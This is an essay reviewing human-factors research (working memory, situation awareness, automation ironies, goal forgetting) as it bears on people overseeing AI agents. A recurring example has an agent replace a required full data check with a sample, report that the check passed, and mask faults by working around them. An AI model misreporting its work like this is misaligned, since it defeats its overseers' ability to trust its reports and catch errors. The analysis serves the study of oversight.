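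Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, concluded that people can keep no more than about three items in running memory. He relied partly on experiments in which lights went on and off and people had to indicate the current light, the one before it or the one before that. Most healthy adults can do a version that psychologists now use routinely, in which they say whether an item matches the one two places back, so Moray overstated the difficulty when he called indicating the light two back almost impossible. But this kind of task takes constant effort, and Moray notes that it imposed a very great load on people who had to do a steering task at the same time.

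Updating takes time even with only two things to track. Garavan (1998), in *Serial attention within working memory*, had people keep two running counts. They were slower whenever they switched counts, even after intensive practice. Garavan concluded that people can attend to only one object in working memory at a time, so the three or four others are available but not in use.

### Facts that have to be combined

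An overseer often has to work out what several facts mean together, which is different from reciting them. In *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005), people interpreted graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, deleting a table is harmful only if there is no backup, which is a two-way interaction. If the backup helps only when someone has the password to restore it, the interaction is three-way.

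Halford and colleagues chose these problems because people cannot easily break them into smaller ones. To interpret a four-way interaction, a person has to consider all four variables at once. If each variable has two values, there are 16 combinations. Participants were slower and less accurate with four-way than with three-way interactions. With five-way interactions, which have 32 combinations, they did no better than chance.

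The limit of about four applies only to variables that a person has to consider together. A press summary, *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), illustrates the finding with the difficulty of following a recipe on a television cookery show. This is a poor comparison, because a cook can weigh the flour without thinking about the other ingredients, even if there are 20. A long plan may contain few groups of variables that reach this limit, but people may miss one if its variables belong to steps that are far apart.

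### Why experts can hold more

People exceed all these limits in work they know well. Chase and Ericsson, who studied the effect at Carnegie Mellon University around 1980, mention telegraph operators who could lag 15 to 20 words behind an incoming Morse message. They also trained a student, known as SF, to remember digits read to him at one per second. His span rose from an ordinary seven digits to about 80 after more than 200 hours of practice.

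SF was a keen runner. When he heard 3, 4, 9, 2, he would think of 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast time for a mile, and store the four digits as one chunk. Even so, he would have had 20 chunks to remember, far too many for working memory. He therefore arranged them in a fixed structure that he had practised, with groups inside larger groups, and recalled each chunk from its place in the structure. He could recall many of the digits after the session, which showed that they were in his long-term memory. His training had not enlarged his working memory in general, since his span for letters was about six.

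In *Long-Term Working Memory* (1995), Ericsson and Kintsch argued that skilled people store information in long-term memory as they go and keep only a few cues in working memory, which they use to retrieve the rest quickly. A reader who is interrupted in the middle of a novel can resume because the characters and events are in long-term memory, and the next sentence brings back the ones that matter. According to Ericsson and Kintsch, people can do this only if they have enough relevant knowledge to store new information quickly and enough experience of the task to anticipate which details they will need later. They also have to connect each detail to a cue that will come up when they need it.

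The classic evidence that this ability depends on familiar patterns comes from chess. After a brief look at a position from a real game, masters can put most of the pieces back in place, while beginners manage only a few. When the pieces are placed at random, most of the masters' advantage disappears. Programmers seem to have a similar skill. Oulasvirta (2006) notes that skilled programmers can build and update large mental representations of code that they see in pieces and in no particular order.

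Air traffic controllers regularly deal with more than three changing items. Stein and Garland suggest that this is because controllers follow meaningful traffic that they are directing themselves, whereas people in most of the laboratory experiments passively watched random, meaningless values. Stein and Garland also describe a study in which controllers worked through a simulation of 30 to 45 minutes and then circled the aircraft on a map that they thought of as belonging together. Those who had used radar, as they normally did, tended to group aircraft that might come into conflict. Those who had worked without radar, which they had not done for years, tended to group aircraft that were simply near each other. Both groups were experienced, but the unfamiliar method left the second group with a less useful way of organizing what they saw.

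People can group details into familiar patterns even in a plan that someone else wrote. A chess master can remember a position from other people's games, and programmers read each other's code every day. But this is harder for a reader than for the plan's author, who knows what each step is for and which details will matter later. A reader has to work this out or recognize it. An experienced database engineer will recognize a routine migration, but agents also produce unusual solutions and revise their plans in response to errors that the overseer may not have seen. At those points the overseer is closer to a chess master looking at pieces placed at random, and has to hold each detail separately. Experiments would have to measure how much less an overseer can hold in mind when this happens with real plans. The chess results suggest that the drop could be severe, although a revised plan normally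 keeps much of its original order.

### The database example again

In the longer version of the shop's migration, an overseer needed five facts to approve the deletion responsibly. For a novice, these are at least five chunks and probably more. For example, "Step 4 gave every copied record a new customer number" has several parts, and someone who doesn't know how other systems use customer numbers has no reason to store those parts as one chunk.

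Suppose, to be generous, that each fact is one chunk, that the manager has read all five and that facts are forgotten at random. To refuse the deletion, the manager needed only two of them, the original instruction and the use of a sample. A manager who remembers four of the five facts has a 60% chance of remembering both. If the limit is nearer to the three items that Moray suggests, the chance falls to 30%. This is only an illustration, because people don't forget at random. They are more likely to remember facts that seem important to them, but a novice may not know which facts are important.

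Halford's limit on interacting variables is less of an obstacle here than the number five suggests. The manager can decide whether to refuse by checking the facts one at a time and stopping at the first good objection, but has to combine some of them to repair the plan. For instance, to see that the undo procedure would fail, the manager has to consider three steps and how they depend on each other, which is near the limit for someone new to the subject but still possible.

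A database engineer would probably see most of this as one familiar pattern, in which engineers keep the old data until they know the new system works. The instruction, the incomplete check, the old customer numbers and the undo procedure all become reasons to keep the old data. The engineer can hold "too early to delete" as a single chunk and use it to recover the details. Stein and Garland similarly describe skilled operators as identifying a concept for the whole display, then using it to search for the details it leads them to expect. The engineer would ask what still reads from the old table, and so might find the undo procedure without having remembered it.

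A chunk cannot contain a fact that the person never learned. The engineer can't infer from a general pattern that this agent changed the customer numbers in step 4, and still has to find that out from the log. A familiar pattern can also lead a person to assume something false. Someone who has supervised many migrations may hear "check passed" and assume a full check, because that is what normally comes before a deletion.

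### When the person can look things up

Nearly all these experiments prevented people from taking notes or looking back, because the researchers wanted to measure memory alone. An overseer can usually open a log, so the capacity figures show roughly how much the overseer can remember while moving from one part of the log to another, or combine without writing anything down. The figures don't show that a person with a good record can deal with only four facts.

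In *Human Use of Short Term Memory in Processing Information on a Console*, Zeigler and Sheridan (1964) let people use both their own memory and a control panel, which the study treated as memory outside the head. Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintained a list of at most three letters. Each new letter went onto the list, or came off if it was already there, and the panel showed the current list whenever they wanted to see it. Sometimes they had to work out the new letter by multiplying two digits.

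Zeigler and Sheridan concluded from the response times that the students tried their own memory first and searched the panel when it failed. The arithmetic made a search more likely, and practice made it less likely. When the students had to memorize the list and its layout after every change, they generally took longer. Two people are too few for firm conclusions, but they seem to have used the panel even for a list that fits easily into working memory. An overseer who tries to memorize everything in case it is needed may be wasting effort.

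The laboratory numbers could also underestimate how much an overseer can keep track of. Moray points out that experimenters usually make their variables independent, while the parts of a real system tend to be closely connected, so knowing one part helps a person predict others. Real operators can also choose how to do the job, which participants in experiments usually cannot. On the other hand, an overseer has to decide what to remember over several hours, whereas the tests are short and the experimenter tells people exactly what to remember.

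Some difficulties remain even when everything is on the screen. The people in Halford's experiment had the graphs in front of them but still struggled when they had to consider too many variables together. People also need a reason to look something up. In Venturino's experiment, many wrong answers were old values that came quickly to mind. If step 8 was a full check when the run began but has since changed, a manager who remembers it as a full check has no obvious reason to open its log.

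## Does knowing what is going on depend on working memory?

Knowing what is going on depends on working memory for beginners, and it seems to for anyone whose screen has just gone blank. The evidence for a link is much weaker for experienced people who can still see their displays. An agent's overseer falls somewhere between these cases, because they can usually look at the trace before answering but may never have seen a plan quite like the one they are supervising.

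### Working memory in Endsley's model

Working memory holds only about four chunks, which seems too few for everything a pilot needs to know to fly. Some early theories nevertheless placed awareness there. *A Theory of Situation Assessment*, a chapter on what pilots know and how to measure it, attributes to Endsley's 1988 work the idea that pilots build and maintain a picture of the situation in working memory.

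In Endsley's 1995 model, working memory is the bottleneck for novices and for anyone in a situation they don't recognize. Attention limits how much a person notices. Without help, the person must then use working memory to combine the new information with what they already know, work out what it means, foresee what will follow and choose a response. Foreseeing what will follow is especially demanding because the person has to hold the present state in mind while working out how it will change.

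Long-term memory reduces the load on working memory. A good mental model tells a person where to look and which changes matter. It also lets them recognize a situation as a familiar type, so they know what it means and what usually follows without having to work it out. They can also use the model to fill in missing information. For example, a controller who hasn't checked an aircraft's speed can assume the normal speed for that kind of aircraft, which is usually right. Practice also makes actions automatic, which leaves more capacity for everything else.

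This implies that working memory capacity should predict awareness well in novices and less well in experts, and that experts should make few of their mistakes simply by forgetting. *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Decision Making* (Gonzalez and Wimisberg, 2007) offers some support for the second prediction, citing an analysis by Jones and Endsley that traced about 9% of awareness errors to forgetting. That figure probably understates the role of memory, because the remaining errors would include failures to notice or understand something, and a person whose working memory is already full is more likely to make those too.

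### How researchers measure awareness

The most common method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. An experimenter stops a simulation at a random moment, blanks the screens and asks factual questions, such as which pumps are running or how long remains before a deadline. The experimenter compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. The questions cover perception, comprehension and projection, and come from the kind of goal-directed task analysis that Jones and Endsley describe. Most interruptions last less than a minute, and Endsley found no effect on performance from pauses of up to five minutes.

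SAGAT blanks the screen, so people must answer from memory and get no credit for knowing where on the screen to find the answer. The experimenter must also be able to stop the situation, which is easy in a simulator and impossible in a real aircraft.

Francis Durso and his colleagues designed the Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, to avoid both problems. The person keeps working with the displays in view. When a signal announces that a question is waiting, they accept it once they have time. The experimenter then measures how quickly they answer correctly. A fast answer means the person either knew the fact or knew where to find it, and SPAM doesn't separate the two. The questions also add to the work, and people who wait for a quiet moment before accepting one will seem more aware than they were while busy.

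A third method is to ask people how aware they feel. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, they give ten ratings from 1 to 7 after the task. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, give the formula as

SART score = U − (D − S),

where U is the sum of three ratings of understanding, D the sum of three ratings of how much attention the situation demanded, and S the sum of four ratings of how much attention the person had to give. The lowest possible score is −14 and the highest is 46. Suppose the shop manager found the migration undemanding (2 on each demand rating), felt fairly alert (5 on each supply rating) and thought the information was clear and familiar (6 on each understanding rating). The score is 18 − (6 − 20), or 32. A manager who had no idea that the agent had replaced the full check with a sample could easily give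 the same ratings, because people can't report the gaps they haven't noticed.

Endsley's 2021 systematic review and meta-analysis of SAGAT and SPAM concluded that both predict performance, that SAGAT detects differences between conditions more dependably, and that SPAM is more likely to disturb the task. She also rejected the criticism that SAGAT relies too heavily on memory. Endsley invented SAGAT, so other assessments are useful. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, judges that SAGAT has the most extensive evidence of validity among 38 tools but notes concerns about how practical it is. It found little evidence of any kind for most of the other tools. Salmon and colleagues wrote in *Situation awareness measurement* that a valid and reliable technique for military command centres had yet to emerge.

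If SAGAT relies too heavily on memory, people with better memories will score higher on it even if they are no more aware while they work. Gonzalez and Wimisberg report that when Durso and colleagues added an awareness measure to a set of cognitive tests, including tests of working memory, it improved their prediction of performance only if people could see the display while answering.

### What happens when the screen stays on

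Gonzalez and Wimisberg tested this directly with 36 volunteers, who ran a simulated water plant with 23 connected tanks. They had to pump water through chains of tanks before a series of deadlines, with no more than five pumps running at once. Each person completed 18 trials over three days. The simulation stopped twice in each trial for two minutes of questions, with the screen blank for 17 people and visible for the other 19.

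Everyone also took a test of spatial working memory. They saw a series of rotated letters, and for each one they had to say whether it was a mirror image while remembering which way its top pointed. At the end of each set, they recalled all the directions.

When the screen was blank, memory scores strongly predicted awareness, with a standardized coefficient of 0.66. (When there is only one predictor, this equals a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.) When the screen was visible, the coefficient was 0.22, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of 19.

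The experiment is too small to show that a visible display removes the need for working memory. Even if the true correlations were equal, the correlations measured in groups of 17 and 19 people would differ this much by chance about one time in eight. Gonzalez and Wimisberg also tested for a difference between the groups in a single analysis and found none, but the predictors overlapped so much that the analysis could easily have missed one.

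The scores for each level of awareness may be more useful to anyone designing for overseers:

| Type of question | Correct with screen blank | Correct with screen visible |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 42% | 75% |
| Comprehension | 33% | 43% |
| Projection | 44% | 46% |

Seeing the screen helped people a lot with questions such as which tanks held water. It helped less with what the facts meant, and hardly at all with what would happen next. (The rows aren't comparable with each other because some questions were easier to guess. For example, one projection question needed only a yes or no.) The water plant's screen, like most agent traces, showed the present state, and people had to work out the future from it. If the shop manager's screen shows that the sample covered 1,000 records, the manager no longer has to remember the number, but still has to work out that deleting the old table will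 break the undo procedure two steps later.

*Effects of working memory, attention, and expertise on pilots' situation awareness* (Cak, Say and Misirlisoy, 2020) compared the two methods in more realistic conditions. Thirty-six professional pilots flew a difficult scenario in a full-flight simulator and answered both SAGAT questions, from memory, and SPAM questions, with their displays in view. Working memory and experience were the best predictors of their SAGAT scores. The predictors of their SPAM scores were experience, the ability to divide attention, and inhibition, which is the ability to suppress an automatic response (tested by naming the ink colour of a word that names a different colour). In Cak's thesis of the same title (2011), working memory and expertise together explain 58% of the variation in SAGAT scores, while inhibition, divided attention and expertise explain 52% of the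 variation in SPAM scores. Percentages from a study of only 36 people tend to shrink when the study is repeated.

The pilots' SAGAT and SPAM scores were not correlated. A study of 36 people could have missed a modest correlation, but two measures of the same thing should correlate more than modestly. Cak and colleagues conclude that researchers should use both. The result could also mean that "situation awareness" covers at least two abilities, one of keeping the situation in mind and another of reading it quickly from the instruments.

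An approval request is closer to SPAM than to SAGAT, since the overseer can normally open the trace before answering. If the pilots' results carry over, a good answer would depend less on the overseer's memory span than on their ability to resist approving automatically. Nobody has shown that the results carry over, and a cockpit shows far more of the relevant information at once than a scrolling log does.

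One result doesn't fit this pattern. Gutzwiller (2011), in *Individual differences in working memory affect situation awareness*, gave 99 novices three tests of working memory and combined the results into one score. He measured perception in one task and projection in another. He inferred projection from how well people responded to later events, so they didn't have to recall anything for an experimenter. Working memory predicted projection but not perception. Gutzwiller and his supervisor, Benjamin Clegg, published the finding in 2013.

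In the water plant, Gonzalez and Wimisberg found, if anything, the reverse pattern. Working memory was marginally related to perception, and they detected no relation to projection. The difference may come from the questions. People who can't see a screen need memory to say which pumps are on, whereas Gutzwiller's perception task didn't depend on recall. And someone who has failed to empty every tank in ten earlier trials can predict failure in the eleventh without simulating anything. Gutzwiller's study deserves more weight on this point because it has nearly three times as many participants and avoids comparing working memory with scores that themselves depend on memory. It suggests that looking things up may spare an inexperienced overseer from having to remember the past, but not from having to work out mentally what the agent's next steps will do.

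### Does expertise weaken the link?

Most of the evidence that knowing what is going on depends on working memory comes from one line of research on pilots. *The Role of Expertise, Working Memory Capacity, and Long-Term Memory Retrieval Structure* (Sohn, 1999) compared working memory capacity with long-term working memory skill, the fast storage and retrieval that Ericsson and Kintsch described. Capacity predicted awareness better among novices, while skill predicted it better among experts. The skill was critical for experts with low capacity. *Memory Processes of Flight Situation Awareness* (Sohn and Doane, 2004) reports the same pattern for spatial memory.

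In a related study, *New Measure of Complex Cognitive Abilities*, Doane (2003) measured skill separately from working memory capacity in 52 student and instructor pilots from the US Navy and 25 other people. To measure skill, she showed them two cockpits for 40 seconds, then had them count backwards in threes to clear working memory before recalling the instrument readings. In some trials, the second cockpit showed where the aircraft would be a few seconds after the first. In others, the readings contradicted each other, so there was no sensible situation to recognize. Experts recalled the meaningful cockpits better than novices did, much as chess masters do with real positions.

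To measure awareness, Doane gave the pilots a target heading, altitude and airspeed. The pilots chose control movements to reach these targets, then judged from a later state of the aircraft whether it was on course to reach them. Novices and experts had similar working memory capacity. Novices with less capacity more often chose a wrong control. Among experts, long-term working memory skill predicted how well they judged the later state. Capacity and this skill were not correlated, as one would expect if training helps people work around limited capacity without increasing it.

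These three studies are not independent, because Doane supervised Sohn's dissertation and the tests are variations on the same design. Gonzalez and Wimisberg offer some outside support. The correlation between memory and awareness fell significantly over their 18 trials, although they had expected it to stay constant because the task was complex. But water arrived in the same tanks at the same times in every trial, so their participants were learning one scenario by heart. An overseer rarely watches the same run that many times.

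The pilots Cak and colleagues tested were all professionals, and working memory still predicted how much they could report when the screens went blank, so expertise doesn't remove the link altogether. How fast the situation changes probably matters too. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, stresses the difference between awareness held in working memory and awareness held in long-term memory, and connects it with the rate of change. The instruction to keep the old table stays the same for two hours, so an overseer can store it in long-term memory, but the state of a step that fails and restarts every minute changes too often for that.

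In a 2016 paper, Meike Jipp and Phillip Ackerman treat the effect of higher levels of automation on awareness as depending partly on the operator's working memory capacity. If so, an average result for people supervising agents could hide large differences between individuals.

### Knowing where to look

Some researchers think the question puts awareness in the wrong place. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins examined how an airline crew slows an aircraft to land. The pilots have to extend panels on the wings in stages as the aircraft slows, and each stage has its own speed. The speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, which is different on every flight, so the pilots can't memorize one set for all flights.

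The crew work out the plane's weight, turn to the card for that weight in a booklet and prop it up where both pilots can see it. Each pilot then slides small markers, called speed bugs, around the rim of the airspeed dial to the speeds on the card, and they check each other's settings. During the descent, the pilot watches the needle move towards a bug and calls for the next stage when it gets there, so nobody has to recall a number or compare two numbers. Hutchins argued that to understand how the speeds are remembered, we should study the whole cockpit, with its two pilots, cards and dials, because neither pilot remembers them alone.

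Dan Chiappe, Thomas Strybel and Kim-Phuong Vu apply a similar idea to awareness. On their situated account, operators keep only a partial picture in their heads and update it by glancing often at their displays. Being aware of the situation then includes knowing where to find a fact and being able to get it in time. This account makes SPAM the natural test, and it would explain why working memory predicts so little when the screen stays on.

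Endsley defines awareness as knowledge that the person has now, so a manager who knows that the log of step 8 describes the check, but hasn't read it, is not aware that the agent used a sample. The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides would tell the manager to read the log. It has practical consequences when nothing prompts the person to look. A situated account works well for airspeed because pilots know from training that they will need it, and when. The manager has no such warning about the change of customer numbers in step 4.

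Agent traces also lack the advance preparation that makes the speed bugs work. A trace stores the fact that the sample covered 1,000 records, just as the booklet stores the speeds for every weight. But the crew move the relevant speeds in advance, when they have time, to the one place where the pilot will be looking when the speeds are needed. Someone has to do similar work for each approval request, and with most agents the overseer has to do it at the moment of decision. A display also helps only a person who looks at it. The National Academies observe that greater transparency in AI systems is useful only once the human's attention is on the system.

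### Does the term explain anything?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study accidents and safety, argued in 2004 that situation awareness is a folk model, a term that sounds scientific but mostly renames what it should explain. Suppose the manager approves the deletion, the shop loses data, and an investigator reports that the manager "lost situation awareness". The shop learns nothing new from this, because it already knew that the manager was unaware of something that turned out to matter. No evidence could refute the explanation either, because after an accident there is always some fact that the person wasn't aware of.

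This is a fair criticism of many accident reports. It is less effective against experiments that measure awareness before anyone knows the outcome, because the measure can then turn out to be unrelated to the result. Wattearachchi and colleagues describe pilots in a new fighter aircraft whose SAGAT scores showed better awareness but whose missions went no better than before, partly because they hadn't yet changed their tactics to use what they now knew. This could not have happened if "awareness" were only another name for success. Still, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, reports a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance.

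In 2015, Endsley argued that most of her critics had attacked positions she doesn't hold, such as that people must pass through the three levels in strict order or that awareness exists entirely in working memory. Wickens agrees with her list of fallacies and strongly endorses the concept, but insists that being aware of a situation is distinct from deciding what to do about it. Endsley is right that her 1995 model gives long-term memory a large role. But the model includes so many factors (attention, memory, goals, experience, stress, the design of the display) that it can fit most results after the fact, which is part of Dekker and Hollnagel's objection. The narrower claims that experimenters have derived from it, such as that working memory capacity matters more to novices, are easier to test and have done fairly well.

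Overseers can take from this criticism that a finding of "low awareness" should prompt a search for the cause. The manager may have forgotten the instruction, never seen the log entry, or seen it and missed its significance, and each problem needs a different remedy. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi write of a load on working memory and contextual awareness together, without specifying which of these problems they mean.

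### Measuring an overseer's awareness

The study by Wattearachchi and colleagues is one of the closest to agent oversight among those that measure awareness with factual questions. Thirty-one people each used a tablet to supervise 20 simulated robots searching for a target. The robots could find it by themselves but couldn't detect hazards, so the person read incoming warnings, marked dangerous areas on a map and swiped robots away from them. The experimenters paused the task to ask SAGAT questions and collected SART ratings at the end. People who answered more questions correctly tended to rate their own awareness higher and to guide the swarm better, with perception and projection mattering most. Over repeated attempts their performance improved while their awareness stayed about the same, so they must have learned something from practice that the questions didn't measure.

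Researchers do not yet seem to have asked questions like these of people supervising language-model agents. The evidence about these overseers' awareness comes mainly from what they tell interviewers, which has the same weakness as SART.

The experiment would not be hard to run, because software agents are much easier to pause than aircraft. An experimenter could stop the shop's migration at step 9, hide the trace from half the participants and ask all of them how many records the agent checked, what the manager said about the old table and what step 11 will require. If people failed only when the trace was hidden, they would be relying on it successfully, and their limited memory would do little harm as long as they consulted it. If they also failed with the trace in front of them, access to it would not be enough, though a larger working memory might still help them combine the facts.

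Asking participants whether the agent ran a full check would tell them that the check is worth worrying about. Gonzalez and Wimisberg suspect that their questions drew people's attention to things they should have been watching. To reduce this effect, an experimenter could ask each person only once, near the end of the run, and mix the important questions with others about steps where nothing went wrong.

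## What does an overseer lose by watching, waiting or looking away?

People who watch a machine do a task usually understand what is happening less well than people who do the task themselves, and they take over more slowly when the machine fails. People who turn to something else for a while forget part of what they knew. Researchers have found these effects mainly in simulators and computer tasks, and nearly all of this work predates language-model agents. They still disagree about whether watching impairs people as much in real control rooms. An agent's overseer may face both problems during one long run, for example by watching for ten minutes and then answering email.

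### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a plant can make the operator's job harder. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The operator also has to check that the automatic system is working, and take over when it isn't.

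Taking over requires skills that fade without use. People usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which makes the job harder than usual when they are out of practice. An experienced plant operator can bring output to a new level smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and overcorrects. Someone who used to run the plant by hand but has only watched it for a long time may perform like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy adjustment.

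Knowledge also fades when people seldom use it. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never learn what those people knew. Mitchell and colleagues similarly worry that people who learn a job with an agent's help may never become expert enough to supervise the agent. This kind of loss presumably takes months or years, so it can't explain why a skilled database engineer would lose track of a migration between lunch and three o'clock.

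Bainbridge's remarks on what she calls working storage are more relevant to a single run. Operators who control a plant by hand remember the predictions and decisions they have made about it, which will be useful for later actions, rather than a list of readings. This knowledge takes time to build up, and some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in quickly without this preparation can act only on minimal information. The manager of the online shop is in this position if the first thing they read all afternoon is "Delete the old customer table?"

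Bainbridge also wrote, citing experiments by Norman Mackworth, that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Mackworth's participants watched a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter or slightly more in each half hour after that. They still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps, so Bainbridge went too far in calling it "humanly impossible" to monitor for rare faults, but an overseer who misses one deletion in four is a poor safeguard.

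Much more happens in an agent's trace than on Mackworth's dial, but this may not help the overseer. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman found that people got worse over time at telling signals from other events when the events came quickly and they had to compare each one with something held in memory. An overseer does much the same when reading a fast trace while remembering that the agent must not delete anything before the full check.

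Engineers often install an automatic controller because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so even an attentive operator may be unable to check each decision as the controller makes it. Bainbridge concluded that the operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable overall. It is more reasonable to ask for that judgment from an agent's overseer than from a plant operator. The manager cannot compare 40,000 records by eye, but can decide whether a sample of 1,000 is good enough.

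A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe is slowly blocking, the controller opens a valve a little further each hour, and the readings look normal until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Agents that work around errors can hide faults in the same way. When the shop's agent converted the dates in 212 records and tried again, it solved most of the problem but removed a sign that the old data had faults that might appear elsewhere.

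### Watching compared with doing

Bainbridge offered an argument with examples, and later researchers tested parts of it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people solve car-navigation problems with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. At the lowest level of automation, people decided alone. At the intermediate levels, the system gave advice, acted once the person agreed, or acted unless the person objected. At the highest level, it decided and acted without them. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

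People who had worked with the automation knew the basic facts (Endsley's "perception") about as well as people who had worked by hand, but they understood less of what those facts meant for the task ("comprehension"). They also took longer to decide after the failure, and lower awareness was associated with slower decisions. The losses were greatest under full automation.

This is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who watch automation instead of doing the task are less aware of what is happening and slower to take over. Possible causes include inattention, too much trust, and displays that give less feedback than manual work does. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause in their experiment was the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving the answer. The unchanged perception scores support this explanation, since people who had stopped paying attention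 should have missed basic facts too. It also fits a well-known 1978 finding by Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf that people remember words better when they produce them from a clue than when they just read them.

If the same thing happens with agents, an overseer's recall of the trace will be a poor guide to how much they have understood. The manager might correctly report that step 4 gave every record a new customer number without having considered what would happen to the old numbers on people's invoices. A person doing the migration by hand would probably have had to think about that when writing the step.

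At one of the middle levels in this experiment, the system acted once the person agreed. This loosely resembles an agent that asks for approval, though an agent may take dozens of actions between requests. The National Academies conclude from the wider research that partial automation leaves people more aware than full automation does but generally doesn't overcome the problem.

What an overseer loses also depends on which part of the task the machine takes over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, divided a fast-changing control task into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out, and gave different parts to the computer in different trials with thirty participants. While the automation worked, performance benefited most when the computer carried out the chosen action. When the automation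 failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. When the computer chose among the options, people had less work to do and were more aware of the situation.

So handing over a decision doesn't always reduce a person's awareness, and may even improve it when it frees them to look around. But an agent carries out actions almost by definition, and in this experiment handing over the actions made recovery harder.

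### Does more automation make failures worse?

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments on this subject, which differed in their tasks, machines and measures. The paper ranked each system by its degree of automation. The degree rises when a machine takes on later stages of a task (the stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out). It also rises when the machine does more of the work within a stage, for example by recommending one action instead of listing five.

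With a higher degree of automation, people and machines together performed better in routine operation, and people's workload tended to fall. But performance was worse when the automation failed, and situation awareness was lower. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the bigger they are, the harder they fall". The harm seemed most likely once a system moved from helping people analyse information to choosing actions.

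An agent that writes and then runs its own plan is well past this point. If the finding carries over, overseers will be least prepared for the rare failures of the most capable agents. Endsley describes a similar "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation leaves people less able to take over. The National Academies quote her as applying this to automation that runs for longer and covers longer sequences of tasks, which is broadly how agents have developed.

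Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. Many automation experiments use simplified tasks and people who learned them that day. Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) instead tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the whole control room and the plant's behaviour. It did not find the predicted trade-off between routine performance and performance during a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning have also argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, and that real automation failures, such as those behind several airline accidents, are more complicated than the failures in most experiments.

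Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation) that the simulator study could not support so strong a conclusion. They objected to the kind of automation Jamieson and Skraaning had chosen and to how they had assessed situation awareness. They also pointed out that the study did not measure routine performance, which is half of the trade-off, and may have had too few participants to detect an effect. They added that the operators' subjective reports did show signs of the lumberjack effect.

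Wickens and Onnasch were defending their own meta-analysis, but their objections about routine performance and sample size are serious. A small study that finds no effect is weak evidence that there is none. Experiments with novices, though, cannot establish what happens to experts, and researchers will always find it hard to recruit large numbers of nuclear operators. The size of the effect in skilled, complex work remains uncertain.

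The dispute offers overseers of agents only limited reassurance. Nuclear operators know their plant thoroughly and regularly practise for emergencies. The shop manager knows much less about databases than they do about reactors and has probably never rehearsed a failed migration, and in that respect is closer to the novices in the laboratory. But the migration, with its hidden dependencies, is more like the plant. Its failures can also be hard to recognize, as when the agent replaces a full check with a sample and reports that the check passed.

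### How people return to an unfinished goal

Automation also gives people a reason to stop watching, because its purpose is often to free them for other work. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found that people with two other tasks often missed the failures of an automated engine monitor, while those who had only the monitor to watch caught most of them.

While a person attends to something else, their memory of the first task weakens. *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) presents a mathematical model of this process. It treats a goal as a mental record of an intention to do something or bring something about, and argues that people forget goals as they forget other memories. Earlier theories often assumed that people keep goals in a special, reliable memory, stacked so that finishing one goal uncovers the next.

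In the model every memory has a level of activation, which represents how easily it comes to mind. Activation rises each time the person retrieves the memory and falls as the memory gets older:

m = ln(n / √T)

Here m is the activation, n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal, and T is the goal's age in seconds. When activation is below zero, the person will usually fail to retrieve the goal.

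Suppose the manager decides to make sure that the full check has passed before approving any deletion, and concentrates on this intention for 1.5 seconds. The model allows one retrieval every tenth of a second, so n is 15. At the end of the 1.5 seconds, activation is ln(15/√1.5), or about 2.5. If the manager then works on something else without thinking of the intention again, its activation falls as follows:

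| Time since the manager formed the intention | Activation | Chance of retrieving it in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 2.50 | Over 99% |
| 1 minute | 0.66 | 90% |
| 3 minutes 45 seconds | 0 | 50% |
| 10 minutes | −0.49 | 16% |
| 20 minutes | −0.84 | 6% |

The last column gives the chance of recall, because activation in the model fluctuates at random, so a weak memory sometimes comes to mind and a strong one sometimes doesn't. The chance is 1/(1 + e^(−m/s)), where m is activation and s is the amount of random variation, which Altmann and Trafton set at 0.3. The manager would need about 35 retrievals in all, 20 more than at the start, to bring activation back to zero after 20 minutes.

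The table is not a reliable forecast for real managers, because Altmann and Trafton tested the model on a puzzle in which a new goal came up about every seven seconds, and 20 minutes is far outside that range. The table also leaves out interference from other goals and help from cues, two important parts of the model.

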